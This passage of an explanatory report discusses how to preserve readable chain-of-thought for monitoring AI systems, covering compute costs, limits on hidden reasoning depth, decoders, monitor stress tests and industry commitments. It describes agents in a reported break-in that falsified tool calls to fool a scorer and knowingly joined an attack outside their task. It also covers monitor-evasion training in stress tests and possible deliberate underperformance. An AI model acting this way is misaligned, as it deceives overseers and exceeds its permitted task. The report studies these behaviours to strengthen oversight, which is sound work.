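| Tokens written | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Operations by the model | 400 trillion | 600 trillion |
| Operations by the monitor | 40 trillion | 240 trillion |
| Total operations | 440 trillion | 840 trillion |
| Waiting time, at 50 and 150 tokens a second | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |

The small model needs 50% more computation to reach the same score. Including the monitor's computation, the total is 91% higher, because the monitor reads six times as much.

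The developer could instead use the extra computation on the large model. With 600 trillion operations, that model could write 3,000 tokens, which might raise its score from 70% to 72%. Measured this way, the tax is two percentage points. In OpenAI's experiment, this kind of loss was small and the gain in monitorability was large. OpenAI did not count the extra waiting time, which may matter more to customers than the computation.

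A small model can replace a large one only where it can catch up by reasoning for longer. If the large model already reasons at length and the problem is near the limit of its ability, perhaps no smaller model can replace it. The most capable systems, which most need oversight, could therefore be the hardest to replace. OpenAI also tested the models on the same kinds of problems it had used in training, so a small model might compare less well on unfamiliar work.

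A developer can adjust reasoning effort without training a new model, so it can reserve the slower setting for risky work. In OpenAI's tests with o4-mini, the monitor's results also improved faster with extra thinking time when it could read the chain of thought.

### Limiting and disclosing hidden depth

The Self system kept its optimized programs readable by fixing interrupt points and letting the compiler rearrange code only between them. A limit on opaque serial depth would similarly restrict how much a model can compute between readable steps.

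In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, at least until tools for reading activations provide similar insight into a model's reasoning. It also advised them to treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms and training data. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

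However, the preference for such architectures applies only "all else equal". A company considers hidden reasoning because it expects a gain, so all else is rarely equal. A developer that rules out hidden reasoning gives up gains like those Cai and colleagues got from a hidden stream, though nobody has published a comparable figure for a leading model.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the approximate depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Reporting on prototypes is useful because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product around it, and because outside researchers need time to study new designs.

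Instead of publishing their architectures, companies could report depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same published method. Evaluators could check the claim by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report a false figure. Pachocki's statement comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's is roughly this kind of disclosure, but without the published method or the outside check.

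Redwood Research acknowledges that depth is an incomplete measure. Agents that pass stored activations to one another could communicate in a form that people can't read, without adding much depth. Companies should therefore also disclose whether their agents communicate or store memories in this way.

Another measure would compare a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. Suppose overall ability has usually risen by two points for every point of unwritten ability. A new method that raises both by three points would be a warning, because the trend predicts a rise of only 1.5 points in unwritten ability. This comparison could flag a model like Astra, whose unwritten ability grew much more than would be expected from its reported depth.

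The proposal also calls for stress tests, with outside experts reviewing the results about every six months. A model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete both without alerting a monitor. Testers first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then train the model to evade the monitor. Some training is necessary because a model that is only prompted might deliberately perform badly. Testers can also examine real misbehaviour and look for the largest steps the model did not write down.

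Under the proposal, companies would have to reveal some intellectual property, including roughly how much of their research goes into hidden-reasoning designs. They would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability. But the proposal sets no maximum depth, so a company could report that a model is very deep, explain its reasons and release it anyway.

### Requiring a tested decoder

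A developer that deploys a model with latent reasoning could keep a decoder for that exact version, just as a software company keeps the debug tables for each release. It could also publish the results of testing the decoder. The Frontier Model Forum's condition that interpretability should offer "similar levels of insight" implies such a test but doesn't specify one.

OpenAI's evaluations could provide it, because they can score any monitor, whether it reads text, actions or activations. A developer could give one monitor an ordinary model's written reasoning and another the decoder's account of a latent model, then compare how much misbehaviour each catches. The decoder would pass if its monitor did at least as well, including when testers had trained the latent model to evade it. Emmons and colleagues similarly present their scores for readable text as a complement to tests with deliberately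 evasive models.

No decoder has passed a test this demanding. Existing ones often get the theme right but the details wrong. They also take a lot of compute. Anthropic's decoder writes about 500 tokens per activation, so even if a developer decoded only one reasoning step in 50, it would write an average of about ten tokens for every step the model took. The developer would also need to retrain or retest the decoder after every update to the model.

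Decoders may be useful even before they can replace text. Pachocki sees promise in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read activations. A decoder used this way only needs to raise suspicions that investigators can check against the text.

### Running the task again in writing

When optimization hides a bug, a programmer can recompile the program without optimization or deoptimize the running code. The proposed equivalent for AI is to save a task's inputs and run the task again in a mode where the model has to write out its steps. Ordinary use then requires nothing extra except storage, and the developer does a second run only when something looks wrong.

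Deoptimized code continues from the same point with the same values, whereas a model starts the task again. Models normally choose their words partly at random, and one different word near the beginning can lead to a different plan. If a model cheats on a task 2% of the time, investigators would have to repeat the task 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. The reasoning they then read would apply to the new attempt, in which the model may have cheated for a different reason.

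Writing also changes the computation, because each written word becomes input to the next step. Once a plan is written down, the model may notice a mistake in it or react to it as something it was trained to refuse. The circumstances can also differ, because websites change, other agents are no longer there, and the model may recognize that someone is investigating it.

Even an identical answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned the same way both times. In the earlier example, (17 × 6 − 12) ÷ 9, a written run might go through 102 and 90 to reach 10. The hidden run might first have divided everything by three, which turns the problem into (34 − 4) ÷ 3. A re-run can help estimate what a model tends to do, but it doesn't show which steps the hidden run took.

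OpenAI's follow-up questions stay closer to the original run because the model's earlier reasoning is still in its context. Monitors improved further when OpenAI asked the same question several times, but OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question. If a model reasoned in hidden states, developers could use this method fully only if they had saved those states, and the model's account of them could still be wrong.

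### What written reasoning contributed to one investigation

The clearest evidence of the benefit comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

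Three people couldn't read all of this, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The reasoning was most useful for understanding the agents' motives. The records showed that some agents had falsified their own tool use. In the cases the investigators saw, the reasoning indicated that the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, and it did not mention deceiving people. The reasoning also showed that agents recognized the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Judged by their actions alone, they might have looked the same as agents that believed they had permission.

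The reasoning was also more trustworthy than the record of actions in one respect. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, but the agents seemed uninterested in manipulating their chains of thought. METR suggests that OpenAI's efforts to avoid basing training rewards on the reasoning may have taught the agents not to worry about a scorer reading it. METR also offers other explanations, including that the agents had read a paper about the benchmark. If the first explanation is right, keeping rewards separate from the reasoning helped preserve the reasoning as evidence.

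The investigators could not question the main model or run it again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Without the saved chains of thought, they would have had to work mainly from the agents' actions and messages, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts they could have found even half as much. That is a guess, and the investigators could still have learned a good deal from the messages, provided the agents had written them in words.

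Readable text alone did not make the investigation reliable. The analysis agents made mistakes, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators partly relied on a model to analyse its own behaviour. They could compare selected summaries with the original text, but with latent reasoning they would also have had to trust a decoder.

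The investigation took place after the damage, so it is better evidence that written reasoning helps explain incidents than that it helps prevent them. To prevent incidents, OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls a "significant compute cost". As the reasoning becomes less informative, the company gets less benefit from that spending.

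Developers can reduce the cost of a safeguard by using it only on risky tasks. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a day at 10 cents each, and longer reasoning from a smaller model adds 50% to the cost. Using it for every task would cost an extra $50,000 a day. If only 5% of tasks give the model access to sensitive systems, using it for those alone would cost an extra $2,500. But it is hard to know in advance which tasks are risky. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, were taking a benchmark test and were meant to be isolated from one another.

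### When competitors do not pay

A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable may have to charge more or offer a less capable model, while its competitors avoid that expense. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it, because systems that can't be monitored undermine accountability. But customers have little reason to pay for accountability if their competitors don't.

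Developers have their own reason to preserve some monitorability, even without an agreement. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, since a company that cannot tell what its agents are doing cannot safely give them more freedom.

In the system card, OpenAI promises to "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI did not explain how it might define the limit. The full wording, quoted in The Stack, lets OpenAI go past the limit if it finds other evidence of alignment. That exception is reasonable in principle, but OpenAI has not said what evidence would be enough.

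Outsiders could tell whether a company had kept a promise if the promise specified the evaluations, the monitor and the lowest acceptable score. For example, the company could promise not to give a model access to its own code unless a monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts after testers have trained the model to hide them.

Several researchers want such limits to apply to the whole industry. Korbak hoped that leading companies would jointly commit never to train an unmonitorable model at the largest scale. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to help set up an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become widespread requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

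AI companies can agree on a goal without settling who will act first. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both thought AI development needed to slow down, but that slowing it down was harder in practice.

Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord containing voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House released with leading companies, is also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered.

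Under the newest agreement, six companies will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Auditors can enforce a limit only if someone has defined it, so much depends on whether the January standards include a maximum depth or a minimum level of monitorability.

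### Could outside evaluators check an agreement?

Outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These evaluators are well placed to do what Redwood Research proposes: interview engineers about a model's depth, run stress tests, and compare a company's public claims with unredacted results.

METR's August investigation shows both the value and the limits of such access. OpenAI answered questions, raised usage limits and supplied more data when the investigators found gaps. But it also set the range of dates they could cover and could redact non-public information from the report. The investigation covered only seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on, and the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment beyond the computing credits, but it acknowledges considering how its wording might discourage companies from inviting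 investigators in future.

Evaluators could probably verify a limit on hidden reasoning in a released model, because they can examine that model and repeat the tests. They would find it much harder to verify that a company has no secret prototype with deep hidden reasoning. They would depend on employees to report one, so a confidential way to report violations matters as much as access to the model. An industry agreement would also require evaluators to have similar access at every company that signed it, and to use a common method so that the results were comparable.

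### Is readable reasoning worth preserving?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks chain-of-thought monitoring was always too fragile to be an acceptable long-term foundation for AI safety. He considers past efforts to protect it worthwhile, but expects strategies that depend on it to fail eventually. He thinks it is a mistake to coordinate the whole industry around this method, and that efforts to make models understandable should go far beyond it. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, agrees that written reasoning will stop being useful. He predicted in September that tools for reading a model's internal activity would match or beat it within a year.

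Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that researchers shouldn't break a useful method early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. They can also measure how far to trust it. Neel Nanda leads research at Google DeepMind on an alternative, interpretability, but he calls written reasoning the best current tool for safety and says that losing it would be a major tragedy. Greenblatt doubts that strong interpretability tools will arrive within a year. He adds that they could overtake written reasoning simply because written reasoning had become nearly worthless.

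Achiam's argument is strong against relying on readable text alone, but weaker against spending a moderate amount to keep text readable while researchers develop an alternative. Developers can stop paying for longer reasoning or stress tests as soon as they have a better method. A switch to latent reasoning may be much harder to reverse. Mallen expects that returning to natural language would be very costly for a company whose agents depended on hidden reasoning. This difference favours keeping the text readable for now, as long as doing so doesn't divert money and researchers from finding a replacement.
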